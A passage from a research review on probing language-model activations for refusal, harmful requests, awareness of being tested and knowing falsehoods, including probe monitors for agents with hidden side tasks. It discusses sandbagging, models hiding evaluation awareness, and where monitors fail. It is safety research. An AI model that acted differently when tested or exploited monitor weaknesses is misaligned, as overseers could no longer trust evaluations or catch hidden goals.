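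Perpendicular directions can still interact, because later layers combine them nonlinearly. When Wollschläger and colleagues intervened on one refusal direction, the activations in later layers also expressed a perpendicular one less strongly. They therefore defined a stricter condition. Two directions r and v are representationally independent if, at every layer considered,

cos(x, r) = cos(x′, r)

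where x is the normal activation and x′ the activation after an intervention on v, and if the same holds with r and v swapped. They found several refusal directions that roughly met this condition, though each new one had a weaker effect than those before it. Acting on several together had more effect than acting on one, which suggests that they contribute separately. However, all the searches aimed at the same example responses, generated with the original single direction, so the directions may be less distinct than they look.

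Two papers suggest that some of the extra dimensions represent different kinds of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds. The directions for safety and content-policy refusals were similar to each other, and less similar to the directions for refusing requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Yet steering with any of the 11 gave much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core set of features that the directions share, and says that other features shape the style of each kind of refusal. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found separate directions for refusing because the model lacks knowledge and refusing because the request is unsafe. Adding either direction generally made the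 model refuse more often, but the reasons it gave depended on which direction was added.

The number of dimensions involved in refusal may also depend on how developers wrote the refusals in the training data. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) studied a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and traced its refusal direction to the training signal from the first token of each refusal. Refusals in training data tend to open the same way, which concentrates that signal in a few dimensions. More varied openings spread it over more dimensions and made refusals harder to remove. If this holds in larger models, a low-dimensional refusal geometry reflects stock phrases in the training data as much as it reflects how models represent harm. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) describes the number of dimensions needed to control refusal as unsettled.

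### Why a cone doesn't defeat a linear probe

A single linear probe can detect a shift along any direction in a cone. Take the weights w = b₁ + … + b_N. For any r in the cone,

w · r = λ₁ + … + λ_N ≥ √(λ₁² + … + λ_N²) = |r|

because squaring the sum gives all the squared terms plus products that can't be negative. The vector w has length √N, so its cosine with any direction in the cone is at least 1/√N, which is about 0.45 for five dimensions.

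Using one probe for the whole cone loses some accuracy, as it did when one probe covered nine kinds of lie. But if each refused request shifts activations by six standard deviations of the noise, the AUROC for a five-dimensional cone is still at least 0.97. The probe would perform poorly only if some shifts pointed the opposite way to others, which the definition of a cone excludes. The same would apply to deception if Kumar's untested cone hypothesis were true.

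A cone of directions that change refusal can arise even when the model reads refusal along a single direction. Suppose a later layer triggers refusal whenever the sum of five coordinates passes a threshold. Adding enough of any one coordinate, or of any positive combination of the five, would trigger a refusal, so an experimenter would find a five-dimensional cone. The five coordinates could also be representationally independent, since separate mechanisms can contribute to one sum. The results of Wollschläger and colleagues therefore show that several directions can change refusal, but not that refusal is hard to read linearly.

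The best direction for detection can also differ from the difference between averages. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared refusals with wrong answers. The difference between the two averages lay almost entirely in the plane where activations vary most, with 96% of its length there, while a trained probe's weights had only 47%. The probe approximated

w = Σ⁻¹(mean for refusals − mean for wrong answers)

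where Σ is the covariance matrix, so it gave less weight to noisy directions. Suppose the averages differ by (3, 1) and the two coordinates have independent noise with variances of 9 and 0.25. Weights along the difference itself, (3, 1), give an AUROC of 0.78. The adjusted weights are (3/9, 1/0.25) ≈ (0.33, 4), and they give 0.94. Two researchers could thus report quite different refusal directions for the same model without disagreeing about its geometry.

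### What probes for harmful requests learn

Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) make the most optimistic claim about detecting harmful input. In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction in Language Models*, they report that safe and unsafe text separate along one direction at a single layer, so a simple linear classifier is enough to tell them apart. They tested this on safety classification, prompt injection and toxicity, in areas from law to social media and in 16 languages besides English. But a linear classifier's success in each setting doesn't show that one direction works in all of them.

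Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, argue that such probes mostly learn surface patterns. They trained linear classifiers on the last token of prompts, in seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. Each classifier learned to separate one set of harmful prompts, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, from the ordinary instructions in Alpaca. The classifiers were 98.8% to 100% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. When tested on new datasets, they caught 0% to 30.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43.4% of those in AdvBench.

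A badly placed threshold can't explain all of this. In six of the seven models, the classifier trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged a larger share of harmless prompts from Dolly, another instruction dataset, than of harmful prompts from HarmBench. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, it flagged 10.2% of the Dolly prompts and 0% of the HarmBench prompts. One likely reason is that the harmful training prompts were mostly questions and the harmless ones mostly instructions, so the classifier may have learned to flag questions.

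Wang and colleagues tested more directly whether probes rely on surface patterns. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its structure, so that a request about making a bomb became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original harmful prompts flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions, but at most 17.3% when GPT-4o also rephrased them. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless XSTest questions. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was nearly as accurate as the probes on the original data, usually above 95%, so high accuracy on that data is not evidence that a probe detects harmfulness.

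The experiment with replaced content may exaggerate the problem. GPT-4o was told to write substitutes that look or sound like the harmful words, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". A model may treat such phrases as misspellings of the original, in which case flagging them is less clearly a mistake.

Nonlinear probes didn't fix the errors. In the 4-billion-parameter Gemma, a small neural network and two linear classifiers each classified only about 23% to 30% of the altered prompts correctly. But when Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether prompts were harmful, the models correctly classified at least 96.5% of each dataset, including HarmBench and AdvBench. The models can evidently recognise the harm, although they may do so only when asked.

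In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026), of the security company Zenity, appended a short instruction asking the model to classify the user's input. They applied a probe to the activation at the end of the instruction, then discarded the instruction so that it couldn't affect the reply. They studied versions of Llama (8 billion parameters), Qwen (9 billion) and Gemma (12 billion). They trained the probe on all but one of 13 benchmarks of attacks and ordinary chat, and tested it on the one left out.

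The linear probes did much better than Wang and colleagues' results would suggest, even without the extra instruction. On HarmBench, for example, the Llama probe had an AUROC of 0.81 without the instruction and 0.91 with it. Averaged over the nine benchmarks with harmful prompts, the instruction added 3.8 points in Llama, 3.2 in Gemma and 0.6 in Qwen, where scores were already high. In Llama and Gemma, an instruction to sort inputs into "A" and "B" helped about as much as one to sort them into "malicious" and "benign".

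The Gemma results suggest that the instruction gathers scattered cues into a common direction. With the instruction, the probe's AUROC on an unseen source of harmful prompts rose from 0.74 to 0.93. In Llama and Qwen, it was already 0.93 and 0.96 without the instruction. David and Fomin don't claim that the probe detects actual harmfulness, and attack benchmarks may share a style that ordinary chat lacks.

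### Adding terms to a linear probe

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, tested whether a nonlinear monitor does better when it has plenty of training data. Their truncated polynomial classifier starts with a linear probe and adds products of coordinates:

score(z) = b + Σ wᵢzᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + …

where z is the average activation over a prompt's tokens. The second sum is the quadratic term. It has a weight for every pair of coordinates, and further terms cover groups of three, four and five.

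For the 5,376 coordinates of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the quadratic term alone would need about 29 million weights. Oldfield and colleagues therefore restrict it to

λ₁(u₁ · z)² + λ₂(u₂ · z)² + … + λ₆₄(u₆₄ · z)²

which has about 344,000 parameters. Each part measures how far the activation lies along a learned direction u, regardless of sign. Two such parts are enough for the earlier example in which lies sit at opposite corners of a square, because z₁z₂ = ¼(z₁ + z₂)² − ¼(z₁ − z₂)².

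They train the terms in order, fitting the linear probe first, then freezing it and fitting the quadratic term to improve on it, and so on up to the fifth degree. The monitor can therefore stop after any term. It converts the score so far into a probability of harm and stops if this is below a chosen τ or above 1 − τ. With τ = 0.1, it stops at the linear probe for a prompt rated 0.97 but goes on to the quadratic term for one rated 0.6. This often matched the full polynomial while using only slightly more computation, on average, than the linear probe.

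Oldfield and colleagues trained their monitors on WildGuardMix, which has 86,800 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts, many of them written to evade safeguards. They held back a fifth of the training prompts for validation. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that are correct.

| Model | Linear, validation → test | Polynomial, validation → test | Gain on test |
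|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.83 → 88.03 | 98.34 → 88.86 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 30B | 95.77 → 85.53 | 97.62 → 85.57 | 0.04 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.37 → 86.70 | 98.13 → 88.05 | 1.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.10 → 83.24 | 97.18 → 84.48 | 1.24 |

The polynomial beat the linear probe on the test set in every model, but by at most 1.35 points. Both detectors lost between 9 and 13 points from validation to test, and in Qwen3 the polynomial's 1.85-point gain on validation prompts almost disappeared on the test set. With 1,700 test prompts, an accuracy near 88% has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so gains of this size are only modest evidence that the polynomial is better, although testing both detectors on the same prompts reduces the noise in the comparison.

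Gains were larger in some categories. In Gemma, accuracy rose by almost 10 points on prompts about individuals' private information and on prompts about social stereotypes and discrimination. These were among the best results of any category, so chance may have inflated them.

The best evidence for the polynomial comes from data it wasn't trained on. On ToxicChat, a set of 5,083 user prompts, the Gemma polynomial caught 82.2% of toxic prompts and wrongly flagged 8.0% of the others. The linear probe caught 78.7% and wrongly flagged 12.5%. Because the polynomial did better on both counts, a different threshold can't explain the gain. Its F1 was 11.4 points higher than the linear probe's on ToxicChat and 2.8 points higher on OpenAI's moderation data. The ToxicChat result comes from one layer of one model, though, and quadratic probes gave no such consistent gain on unfamiliar lies.

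### Curved structure, several cues or confounded data

Confounded training data best explains the large failures. On HarmBench, Wang and colleagues' linear probes for Gemma 3 27B caught 16.5% or 0% of harmful prompts, depending on the training set. Oldfield and colleagues' linear probe for the same model, trained on tens of thousands of varied prompts, caught 99%. Wang and colleagues used at most 500 prompts from each of two datasets. The two groups also read different layers and tokens, but when Wang and colleagues tried a middle layer in smaller models, their probes still did badly. A direction that catches nearly all of HarmBench evidently exists, but probes trained on narrow data did not find it.

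The polynomial's smaller gains don't require curvature either. Suppose harmless prompts are centered at (0, 0), one kind of harm at (3, 0) and another at (0, 3), with a standard deviation of 1 on each coordinate. The best linear probe that treats both kinds equally has weights (1, 1) and an AUROC of 0.93. A detector that takes the larger of the two coordinates reaches 0.97 because it doesn't add the noise from the irrelevant coordinate. A polynomial can approximate that rule and so beat a linear probe, even though the model represents each kind of harm linearly.

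Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions differed between categories of risk, which is consistent with several linear cues of this kind. A fair test would compare the polynomial with a set of linear probes, one for each category, that flags a prompt when any probe scores high. If the set did as well, developers could get the same gain from monitors that are easier to inspect.

Harm varies by degree, so a model might still arrange requests along a curve by severity. But none of these studies measured how activations change with severity, and a better score from a nonlinear probe isn't enough to establish that such a curve exists.

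## Whether a model's awareness of being tested is linearly readable

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition from Berglund and colleagues, under which a model is situationally aware if it knows that it is a model and can recognise whether it is being tested or deployed. Broader definitions add reasoning about its role and setting. Nearly all the geometric evidence concerns one part of situational awareness, called evaluation awareness, which is a model's internal distinction between being tested and being in real use.

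Tests are useless if a model behaves well only when it is being tested, so developers try to measure whether models recognize tests. They usually have a language model search the tested model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, but this can mislead because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. Donnelly and colleagues cite a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, while spontaneous mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Asking every time is also unreliable, because the question itself suggests a test. A probe of the model's internal activations avoids both problems if it detects awareness of being tested and not something else.

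### A direction from yes-or-no answers

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) ran the first probing study, on Llama 3.3 70B, in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. Their main training set contains questions such as whether the model is aware that it is undergoing an evaluation. They ran each question twice, once with an answer affirming the test and once with an answer denying it, and recorded the activation at the answer. At each of the 80 layers, they took the difference between the average activations for the two answers and scaled it to length 1. They scored a new prompt by projecting each token's activation onto this direction and averaging over all tokens.

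The direction reached an AUROC of 0.816 at its best layer, layer 23, on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD) labelled as testing or deployment. Random directions at that layer reached 0.517, prompt length 0.584 and a count of special characters 0.598. The probe also flagged all of a set of insider trading prompts as tests, along with 94% of sandbagging prompts and 81% of role-play prompts. Llama may therefore recognise common deception tests as artificial, which would matter for the lie probes that researchers validate on such scenarios. But scripted scenarios also look different from ordinary requests, and the probe could be detecting only that difference.

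Nguyen and colleagues then told the model to underperform on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the probe direction recovered less than 5% of the loss, while adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. They suggest that Llama doesn't use this representation when it sandbags. Because the instruction was explicit, the model could follow it without using the representation. The steering may also have been too weak, because they added a vector of length at most 1.

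According to Donnelly and colleagues, other steering experiments did change behaviour. Abdelnabi and Salem found that steering test awareness shifted safety-relevant behaviour, though in different directions in different models. Hua and colleagues trained a model to add type hints to its Python code only during evaluations, and steering towards deployment made it add them less often.

### Whether awareness grows with model size

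Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the same method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They scored each model by how far its best layer's AUROC was from 0.5, in either direction, and concluded that evaluation awareness follows a power law in model size. They left out the Qwen models, whose scores didn't rise with size, because they suspected contamination from benchmark data.

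*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) adds Qwen back and tests 11 models from three families, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5. The table gives each model's AUROC at its best layer, that layer's depth as a fraction of the network, and the model's accuracy when asked directly whether a prompt came from a test.

| Model | AUROC | Depth | Accuracy when asked |
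|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.330 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.960 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.970 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.560 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.021 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.031 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.885 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.976 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.304 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.375 | 50.8% |
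| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.430 | 51.5% |

Scores don't rise steadily with model size in any family. Manek focuses instead on layer depth, and suggests that larger models may encode the distinction more abstractly, making it available in earlier layers.

The result for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model suggests a less interesting explanation. Manek reads the input to each layer and counts layers from 1, so a depth of 0.021 in this 48-layer model should be the input to the first layer, where each activation depends only on its own token. Since the direction comes from answer letters, it can be little more than the difference between the starting vectors for "A" and "B". If Manek's numbering is as described, a direction with no information about evaluation separates the SAD prompts with an AUROC of 0.754.

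Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found that the best layer is also unstable. Many layers score almost equally well, so resampling the data moved the best layer across 26% of the network in the median case and up to 83%. The shift in depth is therefore not established.

Noël's main experiment varied the wording of the contrast while keeping the task identical. He combined six ways of presenting the task as an evaluation with six ways of presenting it as deployment. Across four Qwen 2.5 models, the correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, and was positive for 21 of the 36 combinations and negative for 15. Correlations over only four models can easily be extreme, but each combination gave a similar slope on separate halves of the test prompts, so the differences aren't just noise. Differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of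 the variation in scores. Noël estimates that a sound comparison between models needs about nine wordings or more, while current studies use one.

### Thresholds, layers and luck

Nguyen et al. and Chaudhary et al. both chose their threshold and best layer using SAD, the same data they reported results on. Choosing a threshold on the test set inflates measured accuracy, because the threshold fits random variation in that sample. The choice of threshold doesn't affect AUROC, which doesn't use one.

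Choosing the best layer on the test set inflates both measures, because each layer gives its own ranking of the prompts and the best score is partly due to chance. With 200 prompts of each kind, a direction that carries no information has an expected AUROC of 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.03. If 80 layers gave independent results, the AUROC furthest from 0.5 would typically differ from it by nearly 0.08. Neighbouring layers give similar rankings, so the actual effect of chance is smaller.

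This kind of luck doesn't account for the scaling trend. When Noël subtracted the gain expected from choosing a layer, the correlation reported by Chaudhary and colleagues fell only from 0.60 to 0.56. He couldn't repeat his tests of the direction itself on their models.

Arbitrary directions can also score well because the two halves of SAD look different. The test prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, while the deployment prompts are real user requests. A classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993. To measure how much this difference helps a probe, Noël rebuilt Manek's directions for four Qwen models after randomly swapping the "test" and "deployment" labels within pairs. These meaningless directions reached 70% to 116% of the published distances from 0.5 (chance). Nguyen and colleagues' random baseline was easier to beat because it used a single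 layer and could not benefit from choosing the best one.

### Tests look different from real use

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated the effects of prompt format and context in Llama 3.1 8B. She trained a standard probe to distinguish benchmark questions from user prompts of similar length, then trained a paired probe on data where both kinds of context appear in both formats. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

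| Prompts | Label | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue benchmark | Test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User prompts from ShareGPT | Real use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT prompts rewritten as benchmark questions | Real use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe evidently detects the layout of a benchmark question. Rewriting user prompts in a formal academic tone, without changing their layout, had almost no effect.

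The paired and standard probes are both linear, so the standard probe's errors come from its training data. But the paired probe may have learned something other than context. Its real-use prompts all derive from ShareGPT, and its held-out examples come from the same sources as its training data, so it could succeed by detecting ShareGPT's topics. It also flagged none of the prompts in the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench.

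Another difficulty is that the labels are based on where a prompt came from. A user's query rewritten with four answer options looks like a test, while the opening line of a conversation doesn't. A model could reasonably judge them that way, and the standard probe might then be right about the model's state while disagreeing with the label. These labels therefore can't show whether the probe is wrong when it disagrees with them.

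### Detection, speech and steering in six models

A model's own remarks give some evidence about how it regards a prompt. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared such remarks with probe scores in six models of 7 to 49 billion parameters. The paper took its probe directions from 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one mentions a real user and the other an AI evaluator. It tested the directions on 100 user prompts from WildChat and 100 prompts from the honesty benchmark MASK. In every model, the direction from at least one layer had an AUROC above 0.7, while random directions stayed near 0.5.

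Because the training pairs match in style and length, the direction is less likely to encode format. But the test prompts don't match, so a direction that happens to overlap with style could still score well. Heidari and colleagues set their accuracy thresholds on separate data, but their claim about the best layer relies on the test results. In Nemotron's middle layers, the average score over a prompt's tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.3 on MASK, which is below chance. A threshold calibrated on two other benchmarks had the wrong polarity there, so the direction's sign depends on the benchmark.

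Few of the models' replies showed awareness of being tested. GPT-5.4 rated 3,000 replies per model from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model adapts its answer to the test), and gave at least 93.9% of each model's replies a 0. The rank correlation between probe score and rating was at most 0.19 in absolute value, which Heidari and colleagues treat as weak.

Rarity alone keeps this correlation low. If a share p of replies shows some awareness and the ratings are treated as yes or no, then

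correlation ≈ (2 × AUROC − 1) × √(3p(1 − p))

In Qwen3-32B, 5.3% of replies mention a test, so even a perfect probe would reach a correlation of only about 0.39. The observed correlation was 0.188, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.74 for predicting which replies mention a test. The highest correlation for a random direction was 0.134, or an AUROC of about 0.67. In four of the six models, the probe did no better than the random directions.

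The ratings also depend on the instructions given to the judge. When Heidari and colleagues used a looser 0–100 scale, 57% to 67% of replies from the post-trained Olmo 3 models scored above zero. In a sample of 80 replies from four models on which the judges disagreed most sharply, only four replies explicitly mentioned evaluation. Most of the others discussed the role the model had been given.

Steering towards the evaluation side raised the average rating by up to about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo 3 7B and 0.2 in Olmo 3 32B. Steering the other way didn't consistently lower the rating, which was already near zero. At its strongest, the steering was as large as an average activation, and the training pairs contain words such as "evaluator". The direction may therefore make a model talk about evaluation without changing what it represents about its situation.

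Olmo's developers publish checkpoints from each stage of training, so Heidari and colleagues could see when the direction appears. A direction already separated the two kinds of prompt in the base models. Supervised fine-tuning on example replies improved the separation and changed the direction, whose cosine with the base version was 0.72 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 in the 32-billion-parameter model. The direction barely changed after that, with cosines of at least 0.998 between later stages. The share of replies showing some awareness of being tested rose from 0.9% at the base stage to 6.1% at the last in the larger model. Steering grew stronger at each stage in the smaller model, but in the larger one it had its greatest effect on the base version, contrary to Heidari and colleagues' statement that it grew stronger at each stage.

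### A model that marks what it takes to be a test

Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism to get a label for every prompt showing whether the model believed it was being evaluated. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on fictional documents about models that add "§" to an answer when they believe they are being evaluated, then trained it not to mention evaluation in its reasoning. The symbol appeared in 99.7% of its answers to MMLU questions, but this fell to 0.1% when the prompt said that the interaction was not an evaluation.

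The marker covers only part of evaluation awareness. It tends to appear on prompts that the original model describes as test questions (rank correlation 0.42), but not on prompts that the original model treats as possible tests of its intentions (−0.09). It appeared only 5% of the time on the harmful requests in HarmBench.

The researchers then tested whether detectors could predict the marker from activations recorded before it appeared. The detectors included ten linear probes fitted on the original model. They also included the Jacobian Lens, which estimates the words an activation will promote in later layers, and Activation Oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. The table gives the AUROC of the best version of each type of detector, measured just before the model starts to reason.

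| Prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning tasks) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

The BBH row is weak evidence, because whether a prompt begins with "Answer" or "Make" predicts the marker with an AUROC of 0.973. Without BBH, the medians fall to 0.527, 0.657 and 0.562. Even these are somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the marker labels to pick the best of several versions.

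The linear probes did no better during the model's reasoning than at the prompt, even though the model may sometimes recognise a test only while reasoning, when a detector applied to the prompt would miss it. Deep into the reasoning, the probes' scores fell to near chance on WildChat and Triggers.

In tests by Donnelly and colleagues, one direction worked well for steering but not for detection. It came from the work of Hua and colleagues, whose prompt pairs Heidari and colleagues also used. Steering towards evaluation raised the marker rate on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering towards deployment lowered it to 0.2%. But the direction predicted the marker at chance or slightly below on every set of prompts except BBH. These results are compatible because the vector that represents a feature can differ from the weights that read it.

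### The missing comparison with nonlinear probes

None of these seven studies trained linear and nonlinear probes on the same activations and labels, so it remains untested whether evaluation awareness has a nonlinear encoding that linear probes miss. Nguyen and colleagues, Heidari and colleagues, and Manek mention nonlinear probes only as a possible next step. The comparison between linear probes and Activation Oracles comes closest to such a test, but the two were trained on different data, and neither was trained on the marker.

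The studies didn't look for graded or multidimensional structure either. Noël's results hint at such structure, because two directions from different wordings had an average cosine of only 0.37. He attributes 27% of the directions' variance to a part that all wordings share, 40% to the evaluation wording and 32% to the deployment wording. If these parts are independent, two directions with neither wording in common have a cosine of about 0.27. The low cosines could mean that "being tested" covers several distinct properties, or that each direction contains traces of its own wording. Either way, two directions with a low cosine may still rank prompts similarly.

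The marker relates differently to test questions and to tests of intent, which is better evidence that awareness has parts. Researchers could train a linear probe for each part and check whether a single direction works for both. To look for a curve, they could keep the prompt format fixed, gradually strengthen the clues that the interaction is a test, and measure whether activations move along a line, bend, or jump where the marker appears. To supply the missing comparison between linear and nonlinear probes, they could train both on the marker itself and test them on whole benchmarks excluded from training.

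## Detectors trained on large, varied data and used as monitors

Most of the comparisons between linear and nonlinear probes so far used a few thousand examples or fewer. *Telling FIBS*, which researchers at the safety organisation FAR.AI released in October 2026, uses more than 150,000. Its linear probe also makes enough errors that a nonlinear probe could improve on it.

### Falsehoods a model should recognise

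The FAR.AI researchers try to detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements that the model believes to be false. This lets them avoid defining deception, which usually involves intent. They accept three kinds of evidence for what the model believes. The conversation may establish the fact, as when a tool returns a result that the model then misreports. The model may assert the fact once the researchers remove the pressure to deny it. Training may also have instilled the belief, as in a model organism. Falsehoods that contradict the conversation are called contextual, and anyone with the transcript can label them. The other two kinds are called introspective because they depend on what the particular model believes, so the same sentence can be a lie from one model and honest from another.

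Their training set, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. Half of the transcripts end in a falsehood, either a contextual one or one about a well-known fact. In 76% of the transcripts, the user asks about an earlier answer, for example "Did you answer accurately?" Another 18% come from settings, such as deception games, in which models wrote the lies themselves. A check with a stronger model estimated that 0.74% of the labels were wrong. Only 5.5% of the transcripts contain reasoning, and the monitored model wrote few or none of them.

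The follow-up questions test whether a model linearly represents a mismatch between its reply and the honesty of its first answer. "Yes, I answered accurately" is false after a lie, and "No" is false after an honest answer. If one coordinate encodes whether the first answer was honest and another encodes the reply, the false replies are at opposite corners of a square. A linear probe that could read only those two coordinates would perform at chance on these transcripts if the four combinations were equally common. Even if it scored perfectly on all the other transcripts, its overall AUROC could not exceed about 0.71. The linear probes for the largest Qwen3.5 model averaged 0.925 on held-out transcripts. The activations at the end of the reply therefore contain something close to a direction for the mismatch itself, which comparisons of identical denials could not show.

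### Four probes that differ in two ways

All four types of probe use the same six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. The linear probe averages the results of six logistic regressions, one per layer, each applied to the last token of the reply. The neural-network probe replaces each regression with a network of 256 hidden units but reads the same activations. Any difference in performance between these two therefore comes from the neural network's nonlinear decision boundary or from how well each probe was trained.

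The other two probes read every token of the last user turn and reply, and they read the six layers together. The covariance probe compresses each token's activations to a short vector g of 64 numbers. It then calculates the average of these vectors, ḡ, and their covariance,

C = (1/n) Σ (g − ḡ)(g − ḡ)ᵀ

where n is the number of tokens. The covariance records which coordinates rise and fall together across the text. Suppose a false reply has two tokens at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and an honest one has tokens at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both average to (0, 0), so a linear probe on the average can't distinguish them, but the covariance between the two coordinates is 1 for the false reply and −1 for the honest one. The final score is a weighted sum of the averages and of 256 features computed from a smoothed square root of C.

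The fourth probe, which the researchers call axial, is a small transformer. Each of its four blocks first updates each token with information from earlier tokens at the same layer, then combines information across the six layers at each token. This probe makes the fewest assumptions about how the model represents a falsehood.

At test time, the researchers usually append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" They score the activations once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", then take the difference, which largely cancels anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally. This should help when scores for true and false answers drift together, as they did in the conversations that Lampinen and colleagues studied.

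The table compares the four types. Single-layer AUROCs on held-out transcripts are averages over the six layers.

| | Linear | Neural network | Covariance | Axial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, Qwen3.5 397B | 24,582 | 6.3 million | 3.2 million | 7.3 million |
| Held-out transcripts, Qwen3.5 397B | 0.925 | 0.956 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| Held-out transcripts, Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.969 | 0.982 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
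| Held-out transcripts, Kimi K3 | 0.923 | 0.917 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Monitoring agents, Kimi K3 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Hidden goals, median of eight organisms | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

On the Qwen3.5 transcripts, using a curved boundary instead of a flat one reduced the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 7.5% to 4.4%. Reading more tokens and layers reduced it to about 0.3%. The number of parameters doesn't explain this second reduction, since the covariance probe has half as many as the neural network. Token order seems to matter little, because the covariance probe ignores it and still nearly matches the axial probe.

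The gain from bending is the better evidence of nonlinear encoding, but it may be overestimated. The linear probe was still improving at the highest learning rate the researchers tried, so more tuning would probably have helped it. The neural network was also undertuned on Kimi K3, where other settings would have raised its score from 0.917 to 0.946.

Reading more tokens and layers gives a much larger gain, but some of it may come from combining linear signals that are weak at any one layer or token. Both probes that read more widely are also nonlinear, and the researchers didn't train a linear probe on all the tokens and layers at once, so the gain doesn't show that falsehoods lie on a curve.

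### Monitoring agents

The researchers then tested the probes on models that use software tools to do a job for a user. In some runs, the model's instructions also included a hidden side task that the user didn't request. After each step, the researchers appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" A language model marked the first step that served the side task, and the researchers counted that step and all later ones as positive cases.

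On SHADE-Arena, the first of two benchmarks, the AUROCs of the four probes were within 0.05 of each other for all the larger models except Kimi K3. For Kimi K3, the linear probe scored 0.89, the neural network 0.94 and the two wider probes about 0.98. On the second benchmark, BashArena, the linear probe and the neural network both scored between 0.73 and 0.85 for Kimi K3, depending on the question, while the wider probes scored 0.97 to 0.99. In these tests the wider probes read only the appended question and its answer, not the whole run. Reading a few extra tokens and combining the layers therefore made much more difference than using a nonlinear probe at the last token.

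It is unclear why Kimi K3 differs. Its chat format keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the context, but keeping the reasoning in Nemotron-3 didn't give the wider probes the same advantage.

With a threshold that flagged 1% of negative steps, the best probe on each of the three largest models caught more positive steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3, which read the steps without the agent's reasoning. On the largest Qwen3.5 model, the covariance probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the positive steps. The best type of probe varied between models, and for Nemotron-3 Ultra on SHADE-Arena it was the linear one. The researchers set these thresholds on the test data, so a deployed monitor would probably do worse.

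As in Kumar's experiments, the probes could partly be detecting an instruction. All the positive steps come from runs with a side task, but some negative steps come from the same runs, before the side task begins. On SHADE-Arena, these make up 5,875 of the 16,896 negative steps for the largest Qwen3.5 model. A detector that perfectly recognised the side-task instruction and nothing else would have an AUROC of (11,021 + 5,875/2)/16,896 ≈ 0.83. The same calculation for Kimi K3 gives 0.85, which is not far below the linear probe's 0.89. The wider probes' 0.98 is much harder to explain this way, although they could also be detecting how far the run has progressed, since the positive steps come later.

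### More data and more kinds of data

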